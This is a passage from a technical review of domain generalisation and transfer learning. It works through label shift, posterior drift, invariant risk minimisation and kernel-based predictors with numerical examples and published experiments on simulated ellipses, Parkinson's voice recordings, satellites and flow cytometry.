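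A modest sample is enough here. When the true prevalence is 10%, estimating it from 100 unlabelled inputs gives a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. Even so, the classification error rises only from 7.0% to 7.3% if the estimate is one standard error too high, or to 7.6% if it is one standard error too low, because the error changes slowly near the best boundary.

This depends on the class distributions staying fixed. Suppose a new domain has 50% prevalence but its instrument reads 0.8 too low. The mean of the inputs is again 0.2, so the rule gives an estimated prevalence of 10% and a boundary at 2.1. The correct boundary is 0.2, and the misplaced one raises the error from 15.9% to 40.9%. The variance of the inputs could reveal this mistake, because it is 2.0 instead of the 1.36 expected at 10% prevalence. However, if the two classes are exchanged, even the full input distribution is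 no help. When positives follow N(0,1), negatives follow N(2,1) and prevalence is 90%, P(X) is exactly the same as in the original problem at 10% prevalence.

### Learning the link from a few domains

Under the assumption of label shift, a learner can estimate P₀ and P₁ from a single labelled domain and then adjust to new prevalences. Without such an assumption, it has to learn the map F from examples, with only one example per training domain.

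With few training domains, a feature of P(X) can easily match the labelling rule by accident. Suppose five training domains each use one of two labelling rules, chosen by coin toss, and the learner examines 20 unrelated yes-or-no features of P(X), such as whether the variance is above average. Each feature has a 1 in 16 chance (2/2⁵) of separating the two rules perfectly, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 72%. A predictor that relies on such a feature fits all the training domains but is no better than a coin toss at choosing the rule in a new one. With 20 training domains, the chance that at least one feature separates the rules perfectly falls to about 1 in 26,000.

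A real link between the inputs and the labelling rule in the training domains can also fail in a new domain. The hospitals in a training set might all use a lower cut-off when their patients are older, because they follow the same national guideline. A hospital in another country may have equally old patients but follow a different guideline, and its unlabelled inputs would not reveal the difference.

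### What a few target labels can settle

Labels from the new domain provide the missing information. In the opposite-labels example, a single label identifies the domain and lowers the error from 50% to zero. In the hospital example, only patients with readings between 130 and 140 are informative. A random sample of ten labelled patients has a 94% chance of including at least one of them, and lowers the average error from 12.4% to 0.7%.

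The learner needs so few labels because both candidate rules are already known. When the new rule can vary more freely, the number of labels needed depends on how that rule relates to the old ones. Most theoretical results cover one source domain and one target domain, and they differ in what they assume the two have in common.

Scott assumes that the probability of label 1 in the source is a strictly increasing function of its probability in the target, so both domains rank inputs in the same order. The function is unknown, and P(X) may also change, although Scott reserves the term "posterior drift" for cases where P(X) stays the same. Label shift fits this model because a change in prevalence changes the probabilities but not their order. The model excludes reversed labels because they would reverse the order.

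For some tasks, the shared ranking is enough and no target labels are needed. Suppose a clinic can follow up 5% of its patients and wants to include as many true cases as possible. It should choose the 5% with the highest target probability of being positive, who are also the 5% with the highest source probability because the ranking is shared. The learner can fit a model to the source data, score the unlabelled target patients and set the cut-off so that 5% lie above it. The source data must cover the target inputs, but the two input distributions can otherwise be very different. To minimise the error rate, a classifier also needs the point where the target probability passes 50%, which the ranking does not show.

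**The same best label.** Cai and Wei, whose model keeps the most probable label the same in both domains, ask how many target labels a source label is worth. Let η_S(x) and η_T(x) be the probabilities of label 1 in the source and target. Their condition is

|η_S(x) − ½| ≥ C · |η_T(x) − ½|^r,

where C is a constant. The exponent r describes how clear the source labels are where the target labels are uncertain. Take C = 1 and an input whose target probability is 51%. The source probability is then at least 60% if r = ½, 51% if r = 1 and 50.01% if r = 2. Finding the more likely label takes roughly one over the squared distance from ½, which is 100, 10,000 and 100 million labels.

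The main result is a minimax rate, the excess error of the best possible learner on the hardest problem that meets the assumptions. With m source labels and n target labels, it is of order

[ m^((2s+d)/(2rs+d)) + n ]^( −s(1+a)/(2s+d) ).

Here d is the number of features. The smoothness s, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly η_T changes with x. The margin exponent a is large if few inputs have target probabilities near 50%.

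The expression in square brackets acts as the total number of target labels. Ignoring constants, with two features (d = 2) and s = 1, 10,000 source labels count as about 215,000 target labels if r = ½, 10,000 if r = 1 and 460 if r = 2. The outer exponent determines how fast the excess error falls as this total grows. With a = 1 and two features, the exponent is −½, so halving the excess error takes four times as many labels. With ten features, it is −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many.

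Target labels speed up learning in this model, but the excess error still falls to zero without them (n = 0), because the best label for every input can be learned from enough source data. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, extend the result to problems where the source's labelling rule is also smooth. The form of the rate then depends on the relative smoothness of the two rules.

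**A simple change in the log-odds.** Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, allow the best label to change. They work with the log-odds of label 1, ln(p/(1 − p)), and assume

target log-odds(x) = source log-odds(x) + b · t(x),

where t(x) is a short list of known features and b is a list of unknown coefficients. In the label-shift example, a change from 50% to 10% prevalence subtracts ln 9, or 2.2, from the log-odds at every x. Here t(x) is the constant 1, and the adjustment moves the boundary from 1.0 to 2.1.

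The method fits any suitable model to the source and then estimates b by logistic regression on the target labels, with the source log-odds held fixed. For k coefficients, the excess error is at most of order

( ρ_m √(ln n) + √(k/n) )^(1+a),

where ρ_m is the error in estimating the source probabilities. For a standard class of smooth source rules, Maity and colleagues prove that no method can do better, apart from the logarithm. The complicated part of the rule comes from the large source sample, and the target labels only have to determine k numbers.

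The term √(k/n) remains however large the source is. To see why, suppose source labels are fair coin tosses at every input, while target labels are tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The source data then give no information about which label is more common in the target. If the true share of 1s is 55%, a learner that picks the more common label in a sample of 100 target labels will pick the wrong one about 16% of the time, which lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points. A learner that must allow for such a bias needs target labels even when the two domains happen to be identical.

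Maity and colleagues tested the method on UK Biobank, a large health database, using 34 health and demographic variables to predict who would die within ten years. The source was 233,810 participants who described themselves as White, and the target was 10,699 who described themselves as Asian. For logistic regression, they kept the source model's 561 pairwise interactions and re-estimated the 34 main effects on the target. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, they added a linear function of the 34 variables to its log-odds.

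| Model, tested on Asian participants | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, source only | 72.8% | 0.769 |
| Logistic regression, target only | 70.1% | 0.751 |
| Logistic regression, adjusted | 74.5% | 0.773 |
| Random forest, source only | 67.1% | 0.814 |
| Random forest, target only | 66.4% | 0.805 |
| Random forest, adjusted | 76.1% | 0.814 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among people who died and the accuracy among people who survived. AUC is the probability that a person who died has a higher score than one who survived, so it measures only the ranking. The adjustment barely changed the ranking in either case, which suggests that most of the gain came from a better cut-off. This fits Scott's model, in which only the ranking carries over, not the cut-off. The evidence is limited, because only about 250 of the Asian participants died in the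 ten years. The detection rates for this group are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 deaths in the test set. If so, the rise from 68% to 74% for logistic regression is three more deaths detected.

**A moved boundary.** Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, make no assumption about how the probabilities in the two domains are related. They assume instead that a simple movement, such as a translation or rotation with p unknown parameters, carries the source's decision boundary to within a distance δ of the target's. Their method has four steps:

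1. Train a support vector machine on the source.
2. Use half of the target labels to find the movement of its boundary that makes the fewest errors.
3. Train another support vector machine on the same half of the target labels alone.
4. Use the other half to choose the best of three classifiers: the source model, the moved model and the target-only model.

The last step guards against negative transfer, where source data make the result worse than target data alone would. The excess error is at most about the smaller of two bounds, one for the target-only model and one for the moved model, plus a small error from selecting between them. The bound for the moved model has three parts: the error of the source model, a term that grows with δ, and an estimation error of order (p ln n / n)^((1+a)/(2+a)). The exponent lies between ½ and 1 and does not depend on the number of features, because the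 target labels are used to estimate only p parameters. Hu and Lin (2024), in *Transfer Learning Meets Functional Linear Regression*, prove a similar guarantee for regression. Their estimator does at least as well as the classical one that uses only target data, even if the source and target relationships are very different.

The original two-domain example fits this model exactly, because moving the source boundary from −1 to +1 makes it correct in the target. With n labelled target points, a threshold midway between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest input labelled 1 misclassifies about 1/(2n) of inputs. Fifty labels therefore give an error of about 1%. Using the sample mean of unlabelled inputs as the threshold takes about 1,000 inputs to reach the same error. The labelled method also works in the covariate-shift version, where the sample mean is the wrong threshold however large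 the sample.

In simulations with 2,000 source and usually 400 target examples, Wang and Ning's method had the lowest error in most settings, especially with curved boundaries or many features. In two of the three designs, however, the boundary moved exactly as the method assumes. The method was less accurate when the boundary moved a long way, which can make one class very rare.

Wang and Ning also applied a version of the method to earnings data to decide who benefits from a high-school diploma. The source was a survey of 15,992 people and the target was 180 participants in an employment programme. The method scored 1.72, compared with 0.31 for the source-only rule and −0.58 for the target-only rule. This is weak evidence, because they describe the scores as means of log(1 + earnings), which cannot be negative, and give no margins of error. They acknowledge that a user will rarely know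 which kind of movement to expect, and suggest trying simple ones and keeping whichever does best on held-out data.

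## Theory: the case for one predictor for all domains

Unlabelled samples, metadata and target labels must all come from the new domain, and they can be missing or wrong. A predictor that must label the first input before seeing any others has no estimate of P(X), and wrong metadata, such as the wrong instrument tags, can be more harmful than no metadata. The theory of f(P, x) also covers only new domains drawn from the same meta-distribution as the training domains. A fixed predictor can avoid all these problems if it relies on features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain.

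*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most of the cows are photographed in green pastures, perhaps 80% in one country and 90% in another. A classifier that relies on the background fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The relation between background and label varies between the two countries, but the relation between the animal's shape and the label does not. P(Y|X), where X is the whole image, therefore changes, while P(Y|Φ(X)) stays the same if the representation Φ(X) keeps the shape and drops the background.

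Arjovsky and colleagues also give a regression example. X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance v, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance v, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1, so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The two training domains have v = 10 and v = 20. The best prediction from both inputs is X₁/(v+1) + X₂·v/(v+1), so its weights depend on the domain. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁, whatever v is. Pooled training with both inputs gives 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂.

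| Domain | Squared error, pooled training | Squared error, X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training, v = 10 | 0.92 | 10 |
| Training, v = 20 | 0.96 | 20 |
| New, v = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| New, v = 10, with X₂ stuck at 1,000 | about 879,000 | 10 |

The stable predictor has 11 to 21 times the error of the pooled predictor in the training domains, but its error stays bounded under changes that no training domain contained.

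### Aligning the input distributions

It is difficult to find such features without knowing which they are. Muandet and colleagues proposed the earliest method, which is to look for features whose distribution is the same in every domain. They represent each domain's P(X) by its kernel embedding, the smoothed histogram that Blanchard and colleagues also use. The "distributional variance" is the average squared distance of these embeddings from their mean. It is zero only if all the input distributions are identical, and it is 0.14 in the two-domain example.

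The algorithm chooses a transformation of the inputs by maximising a ratio. The numerator measures how much information about the label the transformed inputs retain, and the denominator adds the distributional variance to a penalty on the size of the transformation. Solving a standard eigenvalue problem gives the transformation. Muandet and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between training error and expected error in new domains. The bound shrinks as the distributional variance falls, but the training error could still rise. They expect the numerator to keep the training error low but say there is no rigorous proof of this.

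Equal distributions of Φ(X) across domains are useful only if P(Y|Φ(X)) is equal too. Muandet and colleagues therefore assume that P(Y|X) is stable or varies smoothly with P(X), and leave open what to do when the labelling rules differ substantially. Zhao and colleagues showed that aligning the distributions of Φ(X) can create posterior drift even when P(Y|X) is the same in every domain.

### Does the labelling rule change in flow cytometry?

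Muandet and colleagues describe P(Y|X) in flow cytometry as largely stable, whereas Blanchard and colleagues allow it to vary between patients. The two positions are closer than they look, because Muandet and colleagues also write in their conclusion that an expert cannot gate every patient in the same way, since patients vary. They also ran their transformation together with the 2011 kernel on distributions, and Blanchard and colleagues call the two approaches complementary.

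The remaining disagreement is an empirical one about how often the same reading has different labels in different patients. The way laboratories produce the labels suggests that this happens. According to Ji, Nalisnick and Smyth (2017), in *Mondrian Processes for Flow Cytometry Analysis*, technicians draw their boxes around potential clusters, so if a cluster sits higher in one patient's plot, the box moves with it. But if the clusters are far enough apart, one fixed boundary could separate them in every patient despite the drift.

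Reports of success or difficulty do not settle whether the labelling rule changes between domains. *optimalFlow* (2019) warns that technical and biological variability makes supervised learning difficult for flow cytometry data, but variability in P(X) alone could explain this difficulty. *GateNet* (2023) reports reliable gating of new samples after training on only four carefully gated ones, and well-separated clusters could explain this success.

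A more direct test would be to fit a separate classifier to each patient's labels and compare these, on held-out cells, with a single fixed classifier trained on labelled cells from all the same patients. If the fixed classifier does as well, any change in the labelling rule is harmless. If it does worse, and more capacity does not close the gap, the best label for a reading must differ between patients. Giving the fixed classifier P(X), estimated from each patient's unlabelled cells, as an extra input would then show how much of the loss can be recovered.

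*CytOpT* (2020) describes public data that suit part of this test. Seven laboratories each measured three replicates of blood samples from the same three patients, giving 63 data sets. One centre gated them all by hand. If the same reading from the same patient has different labels in two laboratories, the cause must be the measurement or the gating, not the patient's biology. Disagreement between replicates within one laboratory shows how much of this difference is noise. But three patients are too few to measure how the labelling rule varies between patients.

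### Aligning the inputs within each class

Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, doubt that P(Y|X) is stable in general. They argue that if X causes Y, the process that generates X is separate from the mechanism that turns X into Y, so P(X) can change without affecting P(Y|X). If Y causes X, P(X) and P(Y|X) usually change together. In face recognition, for example, a person's identity (Y) determines what the camera records (X). If each viewpoint is a domain, P(X|Y) differs between domains, and by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) generally does too.

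Their method therefore looks for a transformation h(X) whose distribution *within each class* is the same in every domain. For cytometry, this would match lymphocytes with lymphocytes without forcing a sample with 10% lymphocytes to look like one with 40%. Estimates for a class with few examples are noisy, so the method also compares whole domains after giving every class equal weight.

If P(h(X)|Y) and P(Y) are both the same in every domain, then P(Y|h(X)) is too, and one classifier is right for all of them. If P(Y) changes, label shift remains. Li and colleagues expect this to matter little when h(X) predicts the label well, and a calculation supports this. In the earlier label-shift example, where the class means are two standard deviations apart, applying the boundary for 50% prevalence to a domain with 10% prevalence raises the error from 7.0% to 15.9%. With means four standard deviations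 apart, the error rises only from 1.2% to 2.3%.

A different weakness appears in a counterexample from Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*. The label is 1 when a hidden quantity c is at least zero. The predictor receives x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where the offset a is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain. The hidden quantity is uniform within each class, over these ranges:

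| Domain | Offset a | c when Y = 1 | c when Y = 0 | x₁ when Y = 1 | x₁ when Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains, so it satisfies the alignment condition. The rule "x₁ is at least 1.5" classifies the training data perfectly, but in the test domain it correctly classifies only a quarter of the positives and its accuracy is 62.5%. The rule "x₁ − x₂ is at least 0" is perfect in all three domains, but x₁ − x₂ does not satisfy the alignment condition. The labelling rule is the same in all three domains, so class-conditional alignment can fail under covariate shift alone.

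Mahajan and colleagues prove that alignment yields a generalisable classifier if the stable feature c has the same distribution within each class in every domain, so the failure requires these distributions to differ. In practice they often do, as handwriting does between people. In a second, synthetic test, the stable feature had the same distribution in both training domains, but three class-conditional methods reached only 56% to 65% accuracy in the test domain. A simpler feature was 100% reliable in one training domain and 90% reliable in the other, but misleading in the test domain. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that networks learn the simple feature first and then keep it because it also satisfies the alignment condition. They propose giving the same representation to inputs that come from the same object, such as two views of one item. This raised test accuracy to 78% when the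 matches were known, but most datasets do not record which inputs match.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues drop the requirement that features have equal distributions. They require only that one classifier w, applied to the features Φ(X), is the best possible classifier of those features in every training domain. With R_i for the risk in domain i, invariant risk minimisation solves

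minimise Σ_i R_i(w∘Φ), where w must minimise R_i(w∘Φ) in every training domain i.

For squared error and cross-entropy (logarithmic loss), the condition means that the average label given Φ(X) is the same in every domain, wherever the features overlap.

Solving this exactly is hard, because each domain adds an optimisation problem inside the main one. The practical version lets Φ output a single score, multiplies the score by a number w, and penalises any domain in which changing w away from 1 would lower the risk:

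minimise Σ_i [ R_i(Φ) + ρ · (slope of R_i(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

Causal models motivate the use of one predictor for all domains. They describe how each variable arises from its direct causes plus noise. A new domain may change any of these mechanisms except the one that produces Y. For Y, the average given its direct causes must stay fixed, and the noise may vary only within a finite range. Under these conditions, a predictor is invariant across all possible domains exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and this predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk. P(Y|X) can therefore change drastically between domains, as long as the average of Y given its causes stays the same and the causes can be recovered from X.

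Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. They labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green to match its resulting label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. The digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, while the colour is more reliable than the digit in training but wrong 90% of the time in the test domain.

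After pooled training, a score based on colour alone would have a confidence of about 85%, which is too high for the first domain and too low for the second. Shrinking the score would lower the risk in the first domain and stretching it would lower the risk in the second, so the penalty is positive in both. A score based on the digit, with 75% confidence, has no penalty in either domain.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
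|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

When the digit and the colour conflict, the label follows the colour 57% of the time in the first training domain, 75% in the second and 4% in the test domain. The best prediction in these cases is therefore the colour's label in both training domains and the digit's label in the test domain. Under the narrower definition of Zhu and colleagues, there is no posterior drift between the training domains, but invariant risk minimisation can still use the change from 57% to 75% as evidence that the relationship between colour and label is unstable.

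Unlabelled test images are useful here too. If the colour contradicts the label with probability p, it contradicts the digit with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, which is 35% and 30% in the training domains and 70% in the test domain. Anyone who knows that the digit is 75% reliable everywhere can solve for p = 0.9, predict the opposite of the label the colour indicates, and reach 90% accuracy, 15 points more than any invariant predictor can. A method that only compares input distributions would probably not find this rule, since 70% is far outside the range of the two training domains. The extrapolation works because one relation is stable, which makes it possible to infer the unstable one from P(X).

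### When invariant risk minimisation fails

Two training domains were enough for invariant risk minimization on the coloured digits. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) ask how many it needs in general. Their model has two groups of normally distributed features, whose means depend on the label. For a given label, the invariant features have the same means in every domain, while the means of the environmental features vary between domains. The learner has unlimited data from each training domain and observes a mixture of all the features.

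For linear mixtures and linear representations, the method recovers the best invariant predictor, except in degenerate cases, if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, if the environmental means are linearly independent, the optimal solution uses environmental features and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

With too few training domains, a predictor that relies on environmental features can pass the invariance test. Suppose the label Y is −1 or +1 and two environmental features each have variance 1. Their means are (Y, 0) in the first domain and (0, Y) in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes between domains, but their sum has mean Y and variance 2 in both, so it passes the test. In a new domain with means (−Y, 0), the sign of the sum gives the wrong label 76% of the time. A third training domain with means (Y, Y) would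 make the sum fail the test, because its mean there is 2Y. Images may have far more environmental features than a dataset has domains.

For non-linear representations, even many domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training domains and behaves like the pooled-training predictor everywhere else. The share of training inputs that fall outside the nearby region shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features, so the penalty is almost zero. If a new domain lies far enough from all the training domains, nearly all its inputs fall outside that region, and if the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error can be above 97%. The theorem proves that the objective has almost the same value for this predictor as for a truly invariant one. It does not show that training would find this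 predictor, and training found something better on the coloured digits. But if the training domains cover the range of possible domains, pooled training should work about as well.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, set a standard that any general-purpose method has to meet. They let both P(X) and P(Y|X) change and treat the domains as random draws. With N domains of n points each, and for typical function classes, the average error of pooled training exceeds that of the best fixed predictor in its class by an amount of order

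1/√N + 1/√(Nn).

Anyone who claims that a method is better should prove either that it has a faster rate or that its predictors can extrapolate to new domains, which would probably require causal assumptions. In a large benchmark comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, no method reliably beat well-tuned pooled training. But the bound concerns the average over domains from the same source, whereas invariance methods aim at domains which that source might never produce.

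### Training for the worst domain

Another way to protect a fixed predictor is to minimise its highest error instead of its average error:

minimise over f: max_i R_i(f).

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) applies this objective to neural networks, with groups of examples specified in advance. Large networks can fit every training example, so the training loss gets close to zero in every group and taking the maximum has no effect. Accuracy is still poor in some groups because the network generalises badly to new examples from them. With a stronger penalty on the weights or early stopping, the objective raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

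These groups all occur in training. Worst-case training can still fail on unseen domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, it amounts to pooled training with different weights on the domains, and reweighting cannot reveal that a feature is unstable if it is useful in every training domain. In the coloured-digits example, a predictor based on colour has errors of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, while one based on the digit has 25% in both, so both worst-case and pooled training select the colour predictor.

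### How many domains are enough

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* sets a target error τ and requires the predictor to meet it in all but a small share γ of new domains. The only assumption about the domains is that some predictor in the class H has reasonably low error in all of them. Pooled training may not select such a predictor. If one predictor has 30% error in every domain and another has 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest, pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

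The number of domains required depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which Dwork, Hu and Shao define by analogy with the VC dimension. Choose a margin α as well as the target τ. H shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set into two parts, either of which may be empty, some predictor in H has

- an error below τ − α in every domain of the first part, and
- an error above τ in every domain of the second part.

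The dimension, G, is the size of the largest shattered set.

In the two-domain example with τ = 30% and α = 10%, a threshold at −1 is good in one domain and bad in the other, and a threshold at +1 is the reverse. A threshold at 0 is bad in both, with an error of 34.1%. No threshold has an error below 20% in both domains, so thresholds do not shatter the pair, and G is 1. If H contains every function of x, it includes the zigzag, which has an error of 13.6% in each domain, so H shatters the pair and G rises to 2.

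Suppose some predictor in H has an error of at most τ − α in every domain, with a little room to spare for estimating errors from finite samples. Worst-case training on N random domains then gives a predictor that, with probability 1 − δ, misses the target in at most a share

γ of order ( G·log²N + log(1/δ) ) / N

of new domains. This falls roughly as 1/N, much faster than the usual 1/√N. For a predictor fixed in advance, the reason is simple: if it misses the target in 5% of domains, the chance that 100 random training domains include none of these is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The term with G extends the argument to a predictor chosen after seeing the data. Dwork and colleagues also prove that the dependence on G is necessary, up to the logarithms, at a slightly stricter target and for a slightly enlarged family of domains.

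G is at most of order V·log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension of H, so any class that is learnable in a single domain is also learnable in this sense. G can be much smaller than this bound. For example, if no predictor's error differs much between domains, G is at most 1, however complicated H is.

None of this lowers the minimum error of a fixed predictor. For two domains with the same inputs and opposite labels, the smallest achievable τ is 50%, and adding training domains does not reduce it. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled samples from the new domain could reduce the number of training domains needed, and cite the original cytometry problem as the motivation for this question.

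### Why one function of x cannot be enough

In the two-domain example, every fixed predictor has an average error of at least 13.6%. Invariance conditions and worst-case objectives only change which function of x training selects, so they cannot reduce the average error below that.

Worst-case training can raise the average error. Among thresholds, 0 has the lowest worst-case error, but it also has the highest average error of any threshold between the two centres. If the predictor can be any function, worst-case training selects the zigzag, because its errors are equal in the two domains and their average is as low as possible.

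Alignment increases error more. A classifier built on aligned features must predict 1 equally often in both domains, but the zigzag predicts 1 for 36% of inputs in one domain and 64% in the other. The best classifier that meets this condition predicts 1 below −2.09, between −1 and 0, and between 1 and 2.09. It mislabels inputs far from zero, whose labels are the same in both domains, only to equalise how often it predicts 1. This classifier also meets the stricter condition of alignment within each class, so it is also the best class-aligned classifier.

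| Selection rule | Error in domain at −1 | Error in domain at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with the lowest average error (at −1) | 0% | 47.7% |
| Threshold with the lowest worst-case error (at 0) | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Any function, lowest average or worst-case error | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Any function of aligned features, lowest average error | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Is x above this domain's mean? | 0% | 0% |

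For invariant risk minimisation, the result depends on the loss. If the loss counts only errors, the zigzag satisfies the condition because its answer is the better guess in both domains. With cross-entropy it does not, because an answer of 1 is always right in the domain at −1 but right only 79% of the time in the domain at +1. The lowest error under the cross-entropy condition is therefore above 13.6%, and it is at most 27.4% because the aligned classifier in the table satisfies that condition.

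In this example, the distance of the true value from the instrument's midpoint does cause the label in a stable way. Its relation to Y is the same in both domains, as the invariance methods require. But this distance is x minus the mean of P, so a predictor that receives only x cannot compute it.

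## Experiments with kernel methods

In theory, f(P, x) reaches lower error than any fixed predictor if P(X) reveals enough about the labelling rule and there are enough training domains. Blanchard and colleagues tested this in 2021 on one artificial problem and three more realistic ones. In each case they trained two support vector machines, their kernel predictor and a pooled predictor, on the same labelled domains and compared their average errors on held-out domains. These models are small by current standards, so the error rates are of historical interest, but the comparison is still useful because the two predictors differ mainly in whether they receive P(X).

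Blanchard and colleagues chose the kernel widths and the penalty on complicated functions by five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times with new random splits. They also tried the multi-task kernel, which treats all pairs of different domains as equally similar and always did worse than pooling on new domains. Their tables give average errors without margins of error, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

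### Rotated ellipses

In the artificial problem, each domain is an ellipse with points spread uniformly over it. The long axis has a random angle between 45° and 135° from the horizontal. Points to the right of this axis have one label and points to the left have the other. P(X) determines the ellipse's orientation and therefore the labelling rule, so the lowest possible error is zero.

All the ellipses have the same centre, so the mean of the inputs is the same in every domain and gives no information about the rule. A predictor needs second-order information, such as the covariance of the two coordinates, which is positive when the ellipse leans to the right and negative when it leans to the left. The Gaussian kernel embedding retains this information.

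Blanchard and colleagues trained on 16, 64 or 256 ellipses with 8 to 256 points each. They tested on ten new ellipses with a million points each, so the predictor had an almost exact estimate of P(X) for every test domain. The table shows the kernel predictor's error.

| Points per training domain | 16 domains | 64 domains | 256 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.0% | 33.1% | 31.7% |
| 16 | 31.6% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
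| 32 | 30.4% | 29.3% | 23.9% |
| 256 | 23.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

Pooled training had an error between 49% and 51% in all twelve settings, which is no better than guessing. This is surprising, because the fixed rule "is the point to the right of the centre?" should do better. In a domain whose axis leans by an angle θ, this rule errs only on points between the axis and the vertical. If the ellipse is r times as long as it is wide, these points are a share

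arctan(r · tan θ) / π

of the total. Averaged over all the possible angles, the error is about 20% for r = 2 and 38% for r = 10. By symmetry, no other fixed predictor can do better. Either pooled training fell well short of the best fixed predictor, or the data differed from the published description. If the baseline was weak, the kernel predictor's errors of 24% to 36% may be no improvement on a good fixed rule.

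The two lowest errors are convincing despite this. The best fixed rule has an average error of at least 12.5%, and it approaches this value only as the ellipse becomes a circle. To reach 7.2% and 1.3%, the kernel predictor must have used P(X) to choose a different rule for each domain. The mechanism therefore works on a problem that satisfies its assumption by construction.

### A simulation with no gain

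Holzleitner and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method in 2023 and tried it on a regression problem in which the mean of the inputs fixes the rule. They used 100 training domains of 100 points each, with inputs between 0 and 1. In a domain with mean m, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7,

Y = 0.1 · sin(3x/m²) + 0.9 − (1.7(x − ½))² + noise.

The parabola is the same in every domain, and only the ripple on top of it depends on m. Predicting with the parabola alone gave a mean squared error of 0.0062 on 20 new domains. Neither pooled training nor the method of Blanchard and colleagues got below 0.0042, despite an extensive search over kernels and penalties. Holzleitner and colleagues' two-stage regression algorithm reached 0.0029. Separate regressions fitted to each domain's own labels reached 0.0008, so the two-stage algorithm closed about 40% of the gap between pooled training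 and separate regressions.

One likely reason is that the frequency of the ripple, 3/m², ranges from 6 to 33, so a single kernel on x cannot suit every domain. The two-stage algorithm avoids this restriction. This is a single constructed example from the developers of a competing method, but P(X) does determine the rule in it, apart from noise, and 100 domains were still not enough for the kernel predictor to benefit.

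### Voices, satellites and blood cells

Blanchard and colleagues expected P(X) to be only partly informative in their other three problems. The table compares results for the smallest and largest numbers of training domains, both with the largest amount of data per domain that they used.

| Problem and data per domain | Training domains | Error with P(X) | Error of pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
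| Parkinson's disease, 100 recordings | 10 | 12.7 points | 13.5 points |
| | 35 | 7.5 points | 11.8 points |
| Satellites, all measurements | 10 | 5.36% | 5.37% |
| | 40 | 4.08% | 5.14% |
| Flow cytometry, 16,384 cells | 5 | 9.05% | 9.42% |
| | 20 | 8.63% | 9.33% |

The Parkinson's data contain about 200 voice recordings from each of 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's, made at home by a monitoring device. The task is to predict a clinician's score on a standard symptom scale, and the table gives root mean square errors on that scale. In each run, Blanchard and colleagues held out seven people and trained on 10 to 35 others, with 20 to 100 recordings per person. The kernel predictor had the lower error in 52 of the 60 settings, and all eight exceptions had 20 or fewer training patients. With 35 patients, raising the number of recordings per patient from 20 to 100 cut its error from 11.2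 to 7.5 points, while the pooled error stayed close to 12.

The Parkinson's task may be especially favourable to the method. Blanchard and colleagues note that if every point in a domain has the same label, the problem reduces to predicting one number from a whole sample. The Parkinson's task is close to this if a patient's symptoms change little between recordings. Using the whole sample would then help, because many recordings describe a voice better than one does.

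In the satellite problem, each domain is the launch of two small satellites. Ground antennas pick up their radio signals but cannot decode which satellite sent them, so the classifier must infer this from the measurements. Blanchard and colleagues simulated 50 launches, using up to 40 for training and 10 for testing. In their table, pooling had the lower error in 10 of the 20 settings, including all four with only five measurements per launch, which does not support their claim that their method's error is much lower than that of pooling.

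The kernel predictor improved most on pooling with 30 launches and all the available measurements, where its error was 3.9% against 5.3% for pooling. In the settings that used all the data, however, launches could differ in size, so part of the gain could come from the kernel predictor weighting every launch equally.

The flow cytometry data come from 30 healthy donors, with 18,641 to 59,411 cells each. Blanchard and colleagues kept only the two of eight cell classes whose proportions were consistent across donors. They held out ten donors and trained on 5 to 20 of the others, with 1,024 to 16,384 cells per donor. The kernel predictor had the lower error in all 20 settings, by 0.5 percentage points on average and by 0.8 with 20 training donors.

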